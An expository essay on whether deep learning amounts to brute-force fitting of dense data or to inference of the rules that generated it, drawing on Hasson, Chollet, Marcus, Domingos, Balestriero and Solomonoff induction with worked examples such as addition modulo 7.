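# Deep learning as brute-force pattern matching or as inference of generating rules, and what each view implies for machine reasoning

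## What the dispute is about

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. The programs are neural networks, which hold millions or billions of adjustable numbers and are now widely used to recognise images, transcribe speech and produce text. Researchers know how to train these networks but disagree about what the networks have learned once training ends. Some hold that a trained network stores and blends an enormous number of examples, while others hold that it has inferred the rule that produced them, or something close to it. The disagreement comes up whenever people ask whether machines reason, and it is hard to settle because both kinds of system can give the same answer to the same question.

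### Networks, training and prediction

A neural network is a function with adjustable settings. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. The network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes a simple transformation of the sum to the next layer. The weights are the adjustable settings, also called parameters. Changing them changes the function the network computes, and training a network means finding weights that make that function useful.

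For that, engineers need a measure, called the loss, of how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent, the standard method for lowering the loss, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In its plain form, the loss scores only the outputs. A network that looks up stored answers and a network that calculates them have the same loss if their answers agree on the training examples, and the people running the training don't specify which kind it should produce.

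A language model is a network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss is −log p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) uses GPT-2, an early language model, as an example. GPT-2 had over 1.5 billion parameters and learned from more than 8 million documents, 40 gigabytes of text in all. It was trained only to predict what came next, yet it could also answer questions, summarise and translate. Many later models write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer.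 This text often looks like reasoning, but the model may not use it to reach the answer in the way it appears to.

Theorists usually treat the training examples as independent draws from a single unknown probability distribution, the training distribution. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, calls this the one assumption that the theory of such methods makes. It is also why programs are usually tested on examples held back from training. Breiman, a statistician, describes a 1970s project to predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. He trained a decision tree (not a neural network) on 25,000 compounds of known structure, and it classified 95% of another 5,000 correctly. Such a result shows that a program has done more than memorise, which means storing input-output pairs without a procedure that yields the output for unseen inputs. It is little evidence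 of how the program would do on kinds of compound that nobody sampled. Much of the dispute is about out-of-distribution generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs unlike those that are likely under the training distribution.

Interpolation ordinarily means predicting a new case from its similarity to known cases, and extrapolation means going beyond their range. (Statisticians also use "interpolation" for a fit that passes exactly through every training point.) But "range" needs a definition when each example consists of thousands of numbers. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. They argue that with more than 100 dimensions a new example almost never falls inside the hull, so practically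 everything a network does counts as extrapolation. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test examples do fall inside the hull in the last hidden layer, the numbers a network computes just before its output. He also found that closeness to the training data correlated with accuracy better than being inside the hull did. This second finding seems more useful, because a point can lie outside the hull and still be very close to a training example, so we cannot use the hull to determine whether a network works by similarity.

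### What "brute force" and "generative model" can mean

Distinguishing what the slogans mean resolves much of the quarrel over them. In computer science, brute force often means exhaustive search, or trying every candidate and keeping the best. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where one could play every candidate program against every other. Deep learning doesn't search this way, because a network has far too many possible settings to try them all. Gradient descent only measures the slope around the current one.

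People also say "brute force" when they mean a great deal of data and computation. In KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), Zachary Lipton reported a talk by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, who said that big data and deep learning both have the flavour of brute force. Vapnik objected partly to the waste, since a baby does not need billions of labelled examples to learn. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, treats this reliance on scale as a virtue. He recalls that chess researchers dismissed the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 as "brute force" search, and he argues that over 70 years the methods that made the most of growing computation won out. Everyone can agree that large language models are brute force in this sense, because the amount of data and computation used to train a network does not show what it learned, and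 a network might need a great deal of data to learn a short rule.

The dispute is about what training produces. Hasson and colleagues argue that neural computation, in brains as well as machines, rests on "brute-force direct fitting", which improves prediction "without explicitly modeling the underlying generative structure of the world". In this dispute, "brute force" means fitting data without a rule.

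"Generative model" has a similar ambiguity. In statistics it covers any model that specifies a probability distribution over data, as the glossary in Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, explains. Every language model qualifies. Multiply its probabilities for successive tokens,

p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …,

and the product is the probability of the whole text. But a table of how often each English word follows each other word qualifies too, and nobody thinks that such a table captures how people come to write sentences. In the stronger sense, a generative model captures the process that made the data. For handwriting that process is a sequence of pen strokes, and Lake and colleagues had built a program that represents written characters in just that way. Whether ordinary training on examples yields models of this stronger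 kind is what people disagree about.

### A table of 49 sums

A small example shows why the question is hard to answer from a model's behavior alone. Addition modulo 7 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so 3 + 5 gives 1. With whole-number inputs from 0 to 6, there are 49 ordered pairs to add.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
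| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose a learner sees 48 of the 49 cells in the table for addition modulo 7 and must fill in the missing one. A lookup table has no answer, because it only memorises the cells it has seen. Another learner might average the four cells around the gap. For 3 + 5 the neighbours are 0, 2, 0 and 2, and their mean is 1, which is correct. For 3 + 4 the neighbours are 6, 1, 6 and 1, and their mean is 3.5, but the correct answer is 0. Averaging fails only where the numbers wrap round from 6 to 0, so it gets 16 of the 25 cells with four neighbours right and 9 wrong.

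A learner that adds the two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 7 gets every cell in the table right. It also gets 10 + 12 right, since 22 leaves a remainder of 1. Averaging can't be applied to that sum because the table stops at 6.

If someone tests the averaging learner on 3 + 5, 2 + 2 and 4 + 5, hiding each in turn, it gets all three right, and the tester might well conclude that it has found the rule. Testing every cell would expose the mistake, but a learner can pass even that test without having the rule. For example, a learner could add the two numbers and subtract 7 if the sum is 7 or more. It would get all 49 cells right, because no sum in the table exceeds 12 and one subtraction is always enough. But for 10 + 12 it would give 15, when the correct answer is 1. This learner has a heuristic, a partial rule that works on some range of inputs and fails outside it.

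Success on held-out cases rules out the lookup table but little else, so it does not by itself show which learner one has. Distinguishing the remaining candidates requires testing inputs on which they disagree or examining what the learner computes. Researchers have done both with real networks trained on modular addition. Breiman encountered the same difficulty when he trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting each run with new random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test set.

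Modular addition is a favorable example for a learner that finds rules, because it has a short, exact rule that holds everywhere. Many things people want to predict may have no such rule. Hasson and colleagues make the general point that extrapolation works only if the rule still holds outside the region where the data came from. Where it does not, a good average over nearby cases may be the best any learner can manage.

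### The same contrast before language models

Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the data-modelling culture assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data, estimate its parameters, and draw conclusions from the fitted model. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well, using tools such as neural networks. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and sided with the other 2%. He mainly complained that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and can be wrong about nature if the model is a poor imitation of it. The statistician Brad Efron objected at the time that this looked like an argument against scientific insight and for black boxes. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts that Efron later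 conceded Breiman had been more far-sighted, since pure prediction algorithms had become the centre of attention.

Deep learning belongs to Breiman's algorithmic culture, but this does not show that it is brute-force pattern matching. Breiman divided the cultures by what the statistician assumes before fitting, and a method that assumes nothing about nature's mechanism could still learn a decent copy of it.

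Lake and colleagues applied the contrast to the learner rather than the statistician. In pattern recognition, they wrote, prediction comes first, and learning means finding features that go with a label or a reward. In model-building, the learner constructs a model of the world and uses it to explain, imagine and plan. They thought that people mostly build models and that the deep networks of the time mostly recognized patterns. The best networks had an error rate of 0.2% on handwritten digits, close to human performance, after training on a standard set with 6,000 images per digit. People can learn a new character from one example, then draw new versions of it and split it into its parts. Lake and colleagues concluded that equal scores do not show that networks and people learn in the same way.

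Their other case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, a network scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after roughly two hours of practice. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but still needed far more practice than a person does. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. The comparison is different for language models, which come to a new task after training on a vast range of text. Lake and colleagues also did not think that neural networks were inherently limited to pattern recognition, and they noted that some connectionist work of the 1980s was closer to model-building.

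Other AI researchers have described the choice as one between function-based methods, which fit a mapping from inputs to outputs, and model-based methods, which represent how a thing works and use that representation to reason. A printed tide table gives the time of high water only for the dates it lists, but someone who understands how the moon and sun drive the tides can work it out for other dates.

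### Three views and where they part

The old contrast gives three positions on what a trained network contains. The brute-force view holds that deep networks succeed by fitting dense data with many parameters, without modelling what generated the data. The rule-inference view holds that training finds compact procedures that capture the generating rule, meaning the procedure or process in the world that produced the data. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, gives "compact" an exact meaning. For example, a one-line program prints the whole table of 49 sums. The mixed view holds that networks both store cases and learn rules, in proportions set by data, architecture and training.

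People who hold any of the three views can accept that the networks are huge and do well on held-out examples from the training distribution. They disagree about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. They also interpret the insides of networks differently. Researchers have found circuits, which are parts of a trained network that have been shown to carry out an identifiable computation, but it is unclear how much of a large model's behaviour they explain.

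The views also lead to different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. On the brute-force view, performance should decline as inputs become less like the training data, while on the rule-inference view it should hold up as long as the rule applies. The mixed view allows for success in some places and failure in others, which makes it easy to believe but rather hard to refute unless its holders can say in advance where the failures will occur. Whether any of this settles the question of machine reasoning depends on whether pattern matching and reasoning exclude each other, which is partly a matter of definition.

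## The case that deep learning is brute-force fitting

Vladimir Vapnik told a conference in Berlin in 2015 that deep learning has the flavour of brute force. He joked that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who isn't, and that in his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force. His serious complaint was that networks need far more examples than a baby does. Zachary Lipton, in his report for KDnuggets, took this to mean that researchers who rely on gigantic datasets may be missing something fundamental about learning. Lipton worked on deep learning himself and did not accept that it was necessarily brute force, but he thought the argument deserved an answer.

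Someone in the audience raised a problem with the comparison to babies by asking whether evolution was a brute-force algorithm. Vapnik declined to guess. If evolution was one, a baby starts with the results of an enormous search, and the examples it sees after birth are only a small part of the data behind its abilities. Five years later, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein built a theory on the comparison with evolution, and theirs is the most careful version of the brute-force view.

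### Ideal fit and direct fit

Hasson and colleagues begin with the textbook example of curve fitting. Suppose a process produces points along a parabola, y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x², with a little noise. A straight line has too few parameters to follow the bend, so it underfits. A curve with far too many parameters can pass through every noisy point but swing wildly in between, so it overfits. The "ideal fit" has only the parabola's three parameters. Anyone who has estimated them can predict y for any x, including values far from the data.

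Hasson and colleagues add to this picture what they call direct fit. A direct-fit model has as many parameters as the overfitted one, but something in its training discourages needlessly complicated solutions, so it follows the data closely and also gives reasonable predictions between the points. It interpolates new cases by local means, such as averaging over neighbouring examples, without encoding the rule that the curve is a parabola. The training examples span a region called the interpolation zone, which contains infinitely many unseen cases. A direct fit can predict as well as the ideal fit inside this zone, but it has no basis for predicting outside it.

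They demonstrated this with a small network with one input, one output, three hidden layers and about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a sine wave with x between −5 and 5, then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions closely matched the true curve between −5 and 5 but looked nothing like a wave outside that range. A second network, of a type designed for sequences, learned to continue sine waves with frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second. It could also continue waves of 3 and 4 cycles per second, which they had left out of training, but it failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

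Hasson and colleagues then kept the sine wave between −5 and 5 but replaced it outside that range with an arbitrary curve generated by a random walk. Someone who had correctly identified the sine from the middle region would now be badly wrong everywhere else. The same network, retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points accurately throughout, even though there was no formula for it to find.

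On this view, dense sampling makes interpolation look like extrapolation. The network gets no better at handling inputs outside the region its training data covers, but its developers keep widening that region until it covers almost everything users ask. A user who doesn't know what was in the training data will see correct answers to questions that seem new and may conclude that the network has understood something general.

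Both demonstrations are modest. Each uses a curve with a single input, and a network's failure to continue a sine wave may reflect its architecture as much as how networks learn in general. Hasson and colleagues accept that a different architecture could do better on a particular frequency, but they doubt that any would solve extrapolation as a whole. The demonstrations do show that a network can perform almost perfectly on held-out data without learning a very simple rule at all.

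### Two hundred million faces

Their realistic example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. Its input was an image of 220 by 220 pixels in three colours, or 145,200 numbers, and its output was 128 numbers giving a position in a "face space". Training moved images of the same person closer together in this space and kept different people apart. The dataset had 200 million images of 8 million people. The network could then tell apart people who were not in the training data, and it scored 95–99% on common benchmarks.

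On the direct-fit account, the network could do this because 8 million people cover human facial variation so densely that a new face nearly always lies among familiar ones. The account also predicts that the same network, if trained on Western faces but not East Asian ones, would recognise Western faces well and East Asian faces poorly, much as people often have trouble with faces from groups they rarely meet. Hasson and colleagues also expect that training on about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, would reduce the network's performance to a human-like level.

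I would expect a rule-learner to fail on the omitted group too, however.

The features that distinguish people within one group may not be the ones that matter most in another, and no learner can discover which features vary in faces it has never seen. If the network failed as predicted, that would confirm that its training data limit what it can do, but it would not show that the network works by interpolating within those limits.

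Direct fit succeeds only on some data. Hasson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2016) shuffled the labels on a set of images. A network still learned the training set almost perfectly, but its answers on new images were worthless. With the correct labels, the same network fitted the training set almost perfectly and also labelled new images well. Hasson and colleagues conclude that the difference came from the world rather than the model. They list five conditions for success: the world has structure, the data sample it densely and widely, the network has room for a high-dimensional encoding, the training objective is suitable, and something in training limits overfitting.

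Someone who thinks networks infer rules can accept both the experiment and the list. The experiment with shuffled labels shows that a network can memorise, but not what it does when the data contain a rule it could learn instead.

### The same claim about brains

Hasson and colleagues think brains also learn by brute-force fitting, so they don't mean the description as a criticism of artificial networks. They estimate that each cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections, which makes the brain a heavily over-parameterised model by statistical standards. They compare learning to natural selection, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding the problems it solves. A network fails outside its interpolation zone, just as a species may die when moved out of its niche.

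The comparison also shapes how Hasson and colleagues treat evidence from inside a network. They regard anything resembling a sine function among the weights as a by-product of the data and the fitting, which the network does not use to extrapolate. That is a reasonable warning about over-interpretation, but it does not justify dismissing every such discovery in advance, because experiments can check whether the network actually uses a structure to compute.

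Hasson and colleagues concede that people can look for global rules, invent mathematics and act sensibly in situations unlike any they have met, and that in 2020 these abilities seemed out of reach for direct-fit models. They offer direct fit mainly as an account of fast, automatic thinking ("System 1"), not of slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Yet they also insist that deliberate thought can arise only from the automatic system, and they admit that nobody knows how far it goes beyond automatic thought. This makes it hard to use their theory to show that machines can't reason, because if brains are direct-fit systems and brains reason, then being a direct-fit system does not prevent reasoning.

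Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, agrees with Hasson and colleagues about deep networks but disagrees about brains. He thinks that networks succeed by interpolating huge datasets, whereas animals need much less data because their brains start with useful structure. Some animal behaviour requires hardly any training. Hasson and colleagues would answer that the senses supply more data than we suppose, and they cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year. For language this answer seems weak. GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 7 billion words. A child who heard 5 million words a year would take over a thousand years to hear that many. Children also learn from sights, sounds and other people, so word counts are not the whole comparison, but the gap is very large.

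### Chollet's database of programs

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, has a similar view of the networks but a very different view of people. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a deep learning model as a big curve that training fits to a dataset, and he argues that such a curve can only store information. He calls a language model an "interpolative database". If someone asks it to explain in the style of a pirate how to sort a list, it will combine stored knowledge about sorting with a stored style, even if no document in its training data combined the two.

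Chollet compares a language model to a database that holds programs as well as facts. He thinks that by learning to predict text from across the web, the model has picked up millions of small text-processing programs, which he calls "vector functions". A prompt works like an address that retrieves one of them. When a model appears to learn a new skill from a few examples in its prompt, he says, it is retrieving a function it memorised during training.

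This account is more generous than the claim that networks store examples, because a stored program is already a kind of rule. Chollet objects that the programs are poor and that the model cannot build new ones. In his example, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learns to add two numbers written as strings of digits. After hundreds of thousands of training sums, it is right very often but still makes occasional mistakes, because it has not found the exact procedure that children learn at school. He attributes this to the network being a fixed chain of smooth geometric transformations, which suits perception but is a bad fit for discrete steps such as carrying a digit. Experiments on small networks are a good way to test whether training can nonetheless produce exact arithmetic.

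Chollet ranks learners by how broadly they generalise. Local generalisation means coping with variation that the training data cover thoroughly, such as new camera angles in photographs of pets. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations within one domain, as a robot would need to do to make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means adapting to radically new situations with little or no new data. He argues that ordinary deep networks achieve only local generalisation. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

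Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the rate at which a system converts its experience and any built-in knowledge into the ability to handle new situations. On this definition, great skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce it by supplying more data. Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, to measure how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its makers could have prepared for.

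Chollet's definition makes Vapnik's complaint precise. Chollet would call a system that learned to add from ten examples more intelligent than one that needed ten million, but the two could end up with exactly the same procedure.

His position has also changed. He now says that o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024, showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence on his puzzles, and he attributes this to "test-time adaptation", meaning searching or learning while working on a problem. Some of the failures he describes in his book, such as about 70% accuracy on digit addition, are those of earlier systems, and ARC-AGI scores have risen considerably since. His criticism now applies mainly to networks that answer in a single pass with fixed weights. But a reasoning model that searches by writing out a chain of thought is still a network trained by gradient descent. If writing intermediate text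 lets it recombine what it has stored, then the network was never as limited as the term "static database" suggests.

### Marcus and Pearl

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the words "brute force" to describe an image classifier with 60 million parameters, trained on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories. He thought this approach worked because the set of categories was small and fixed. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for anything else. Marcus therefore agrees with Hasson and colleagues about the mechanism, and disagrees mostly about how often real-world inputs fall outside a network's training data.

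Marcus's best evidence came from games. A network that learned to play Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, seemed to have discovered how to tunnel through the wall. But other researchers found that a more advanced system failed when they moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus concluded that it had no concept of a wall or a paddle, only responses that worked in narrow circumstances.

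Another of his examples has held up less well. He defined a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and pointed out that people can use the word at once, whereas deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. Language models now do this routinely. Defenders of the brute-force view can explain this ability with Chollet's theory of stored functions, but the theory makes their view considerably harder to refute.

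Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, popularised the description of deep learning as "curve fitting" in 2018. He argued that a curve fitted to observations shows which things occur together but not what would happen if someone intervened. For example, barometers fall before storms, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. The argument is sound for a system that only observes. It applies less clearly to language models, because their training text is full of people's descriptions of causes and experiments, and a model could learn about causes from these.

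### Why fitting every point need not ruin prediction

Large networks often fit their training data exactly, including the noise, which statisticians call interpolation. Textbooks long taught that this leads to bad predictions. The brute-force view therefore needs an explanation of how a network can fit noise exactly and still predict well on new data.

Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and Mitra supplied one with a method so simple that nobody could suspect it of finding hidden rules. To predict the value at a new point x, it takes a weighted average over the k nearest training points:

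f(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = log(rₖ₊₁ / rᵢ).

Here yᵢ is the value at the i-th nearest training point, rᵢ is that point's distance from x, and rₖ₊₁ is the distance from x to the first point outside the k nearest. As x approaches a training point, rᵢ shrinks to zero and that point's weight grows without limit, so the curve passes exactly through the point. Everywhere else the method averages over many neighbours, and their errors largely cancel.

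The spikes this produces are very thin. Suppose the training points lie one unit apart along a line, k is 20, and one point has a badly wrong value. Halfway between that point and the next, the wrong value has about 15% of the total weight, and it reaches half only when x is within about a millionth of a unit of the bad point. The learner has memorised the error exactly, but a new case will almost never land close enough for the wrong value to dominate.

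With enough data, Mitra explains, the method's error approaches the lowest that any method could achieve, for a broad class of functions. But for reasonably smooth functions of d variables, the number of examples needed to bring the excess error down to ε grows as (1/ε)^(1 + d/2). With ε = 0.1, ten variables require about a million examples, which is now routine, and twenty require about a hundred billion. Images have thousands of pixels, so the explanation can only work if natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, as Mitra thinks they do.

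The method also shares two weaknesses with deep networks. It cannot extrapolate, because its prediction flattens out beyond the edge of the data. The thin spikes resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to make a network give a wrong answer.

This shows that a learner can memorise noise and still predict well, with no model of what generated the data. It doesn't show that deep networks work this way, and Mitra is clear that the proof covers the averaging method and that nobody has an equivalent proof for deep networks in general. Exact fitting also isn't enough by itself, since a function that returns the right value at each training point and zero everywhere else fits perfectly but is useless. In some models, error on new data rises sharply as the number of parameters approaches the number of data points, then falls again as parameters are added, a pattern called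 double descent. Something must lead large models to the good solutions among the many that fit.

### The kernel argument

A more direct argument tries to show that trained networks are similarity-based predictors as a matter of mathematics. A kernel machine is a method that keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them:

f(x) = Σ wᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

In a kernel machine, the kernel K measures how similar the input x is to the training example xᵢ, the weight wᵢ sets how much that example counts, and b is a starting value. Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that deep networks are roughly equivalent to kernel machines. If he is right, a network that seems to have discovered new concepts has in effect memorised its training data and matches new inputs against it.

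The derivation is short. For any input x, one can list how much the network's output would change if each weight increased slightly. This list is the gradient at x, written ∇f(x). When a training step adjusts the weights to correct the error on example xᵢ, the output for x changes as well, and the size of the change depends on how far the two inputs rely on the same weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products measures this:

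Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ), at time t in training.

The network's final output for x is its output before training plus all the changes made during training. Each training example contributed to those changes in proportion to its error at the time and its similarity to x. Domingos calls this similarity, added up over training, the path kernel. The network's output can then be written as a weighted sum over training examples.

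As stated in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), the result applies to networks whose outputs vary smoothly with their weights. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* points out that the result treats training as continuous, while real training proceeds in separate steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that the formula keeps its form if the learning rate changes during training. A more serious qualification is that the weight on each training example in Domingos's formula can depend on x, the input under test. An ordinary kernel machine gives each example a fixed weight, so the formula describes something much more flexible.

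But even where the formula is exact, it doesn't show that the model lacks a rule. Take the simplest possible learner, f(x) = wx, with one weight that starts at zero. Train it by gradient descent on two examples of doubling, 1 → 2 and 3 → 6. It ends with w = 2, which is the correct rule for every number. The gradient at x is just x, so the kernel is K(x, xᵢ) = x × xᵢ, and with the standard squared-error loss the formula gives

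f(x) = 0.2 × K(x, 1) + 0.6 × K(x, 3).

For x = 1,000 this is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 3,000 = 2,000. The model is a weighted sum over two remembered examples, and it also doubles any number you give it. The kernel form shows that training examples shaped the output, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a rule from them.

In a deep network, the similarity measure depends on the weights, which change during training, so the network learns what counts as similar. Two photographs of the same dog may have few pixels in common and still be close together by the learned measure. Saying that the network compares inputs by similarity therefore leaves most of its behavior unexplained.

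### What should count as interpolation

The same problem affects the claim that networks merely interpolate. If interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, networks hardly ever do it. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that when points are scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the existing examples only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. They found the same pattern in the features that a trained image network computes. When they picked 10 of its 512 features at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 features, only 1% did.

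*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Balestriero and colleagues went further, arguing that the hull is a poor indicator of how well a network will generalise, and called for a better geometric definition.

The convex hull is a poor test for extrapolation. Suppose a thousand training points lie on a circle. Their hull is a polygon, and any new point on the circle falls outside it, even if it is very close to a training point. Averaging the new point's neighbours would still work well, and it would be odd to call that extrapolation.

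Bonnasse-Gahot therefore looked for the few directions in which a network's internal features vary. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several small image classifiers and found that 4 or 8 numbers were enough to keep their accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull. The more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions and showed a stronger link between accuracy and closeness to the training data. He took this as evidence that good networks succeed by arranging their representations so that new cases land near old ones.

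That is probably the best definition of interpolation available to the brute-force view, but it also covers learners that apply a general rule. With the earlier table of sums modulo 7, a learner could replace each number with its remainder after division by 7 and then look up the pair in memory. Given 10 + 12, it converts the numbers to 3 and 5, finds the stored entry for 3 + 5, and correctly answers 1. The new case is identical to an old one in the learner's representation, so this is interpolation by Bonnasse-Gahot's standard. Yet the learner gets every sum of whole numbers modulo 7 right, because converting the numbers to remainders applies the general rule.

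A network that predicts by similarity may therefore still have learned a rule. The brute-force view also requires that learned similarity depend on the training examples and fail beyond their range, as it did for the sine wave. Researchers can test this with tasks where resemblance to the training examples doesn't help, and they have built one from the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

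## The case that deep learning infers the rules behind its data

A lookup table and a general rule can fit the same training data perfectly, so people who think that networks infer rules need to explain why training would produce the rule. They usually start from an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It gives short programs more weight than long ones, and given enough data it predicts almost as well as any program could. No computer can run it, but proponents think that gradient descent does something similar with a feasible amount of computation.

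### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s in a fixed programming language. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing that string with ℓ coin flips. The learner discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest by weight.

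Suppose only two programs survive, one of 3 bits and one of 5 (real programs are much longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. If the shorter program predicts that the next bit is 1 and the longer one predicts 0, the learner gives 1 a probability of (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/32) = 0.8. If the next bit is 0, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one makes all later predictions.

Programs can also output probabilities instead of definite answers. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, give a short derivation of why the method works in that case. If q(x) is the probability that program q gives to the data x, the learner's own probability is

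S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every program q

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

The left side is the learner's total loss in bits, and the right side is the program's total loss plus the program's length. If a 100-bit program predicts the data well, the learner's total loss is at most 100 bits higher than the program's, however much data there is. Over a million predictions, that is 0.0001 bits per prediction. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) warns that some supposed proofs of the method's optimality are circular because they assume that a short program generated the data. The bound here holds without that assumption.

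Of the programs that output the data, the shortest has the most weight, and its length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. To be sure of finding it, one would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A time limit on each program makes the search finite but still impractical. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and testing a billion of them every second would take roughly 40 trillion years.

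The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The difference is at most the fixed length of a translator between the two languages. A commenter on Furman's essay pointed out that this difference matters more when the dataset is small.

### When a rule is worth writing down

The table of sums modulo 7 is a small dataset. Each answer is one of seven numbers, so recording it takes log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits. Suppose a program that applies the addition rule takes 100 bits.

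| Table | Sums | Bits per answer | Cost of storing every answer | Assumed cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 7 | 49 | 2.81 | about 138 bits | 100 bits |
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 6.82 | about 87,000 bits | a few bits more |

For the small table, the rule saves about 38 bits, which in Solomonoff's weights means odds of more than 200 billion to one in favour of the rule. These odds depend on a guess that the rule takes 100 bits. In a language with no instruction for division, it might take 150, and the odds would then favour the stored table by over 5,000 to one. For addition modulo 113, a size that researchers often use in experiments, the gap is 87,000 bits, and no reasonable choice of language could close it.

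The same arithmetic applies to a learner that has seen only part of a table. Storing the answers takes more bits than stating the rule after 36 sums modulo 7, or after 15 sums modulo 113. With fewer sums, even the ideal learner would give more weight to storage. A more complicated rule takes more bits to state, so the learner needs more data before it favours that rule.

A preference for short programs can also pick a wrong rule. In some programming languages, a program that subtracts 7 once from any sum of 7 or more is shorter than one that takes a remainder. Solomonoff induction would then favour the subtraction heuristic, since both programs fit every entry in the small table.

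### Prediction as compression

The programs discussed so far print data exactly, whereas language models output probabilities, but compression connects the two. The best possible code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. This is the language model's loss measured in bits (dividing the loss given earlier by 0.693 converts it). The total loss on a text is therefore the size of the file one could compress it to, and training that lowers the loss also shortens the file. Slides from Tsinghua University trace this idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who used guessing games in 1951 to estimate the information content of English.

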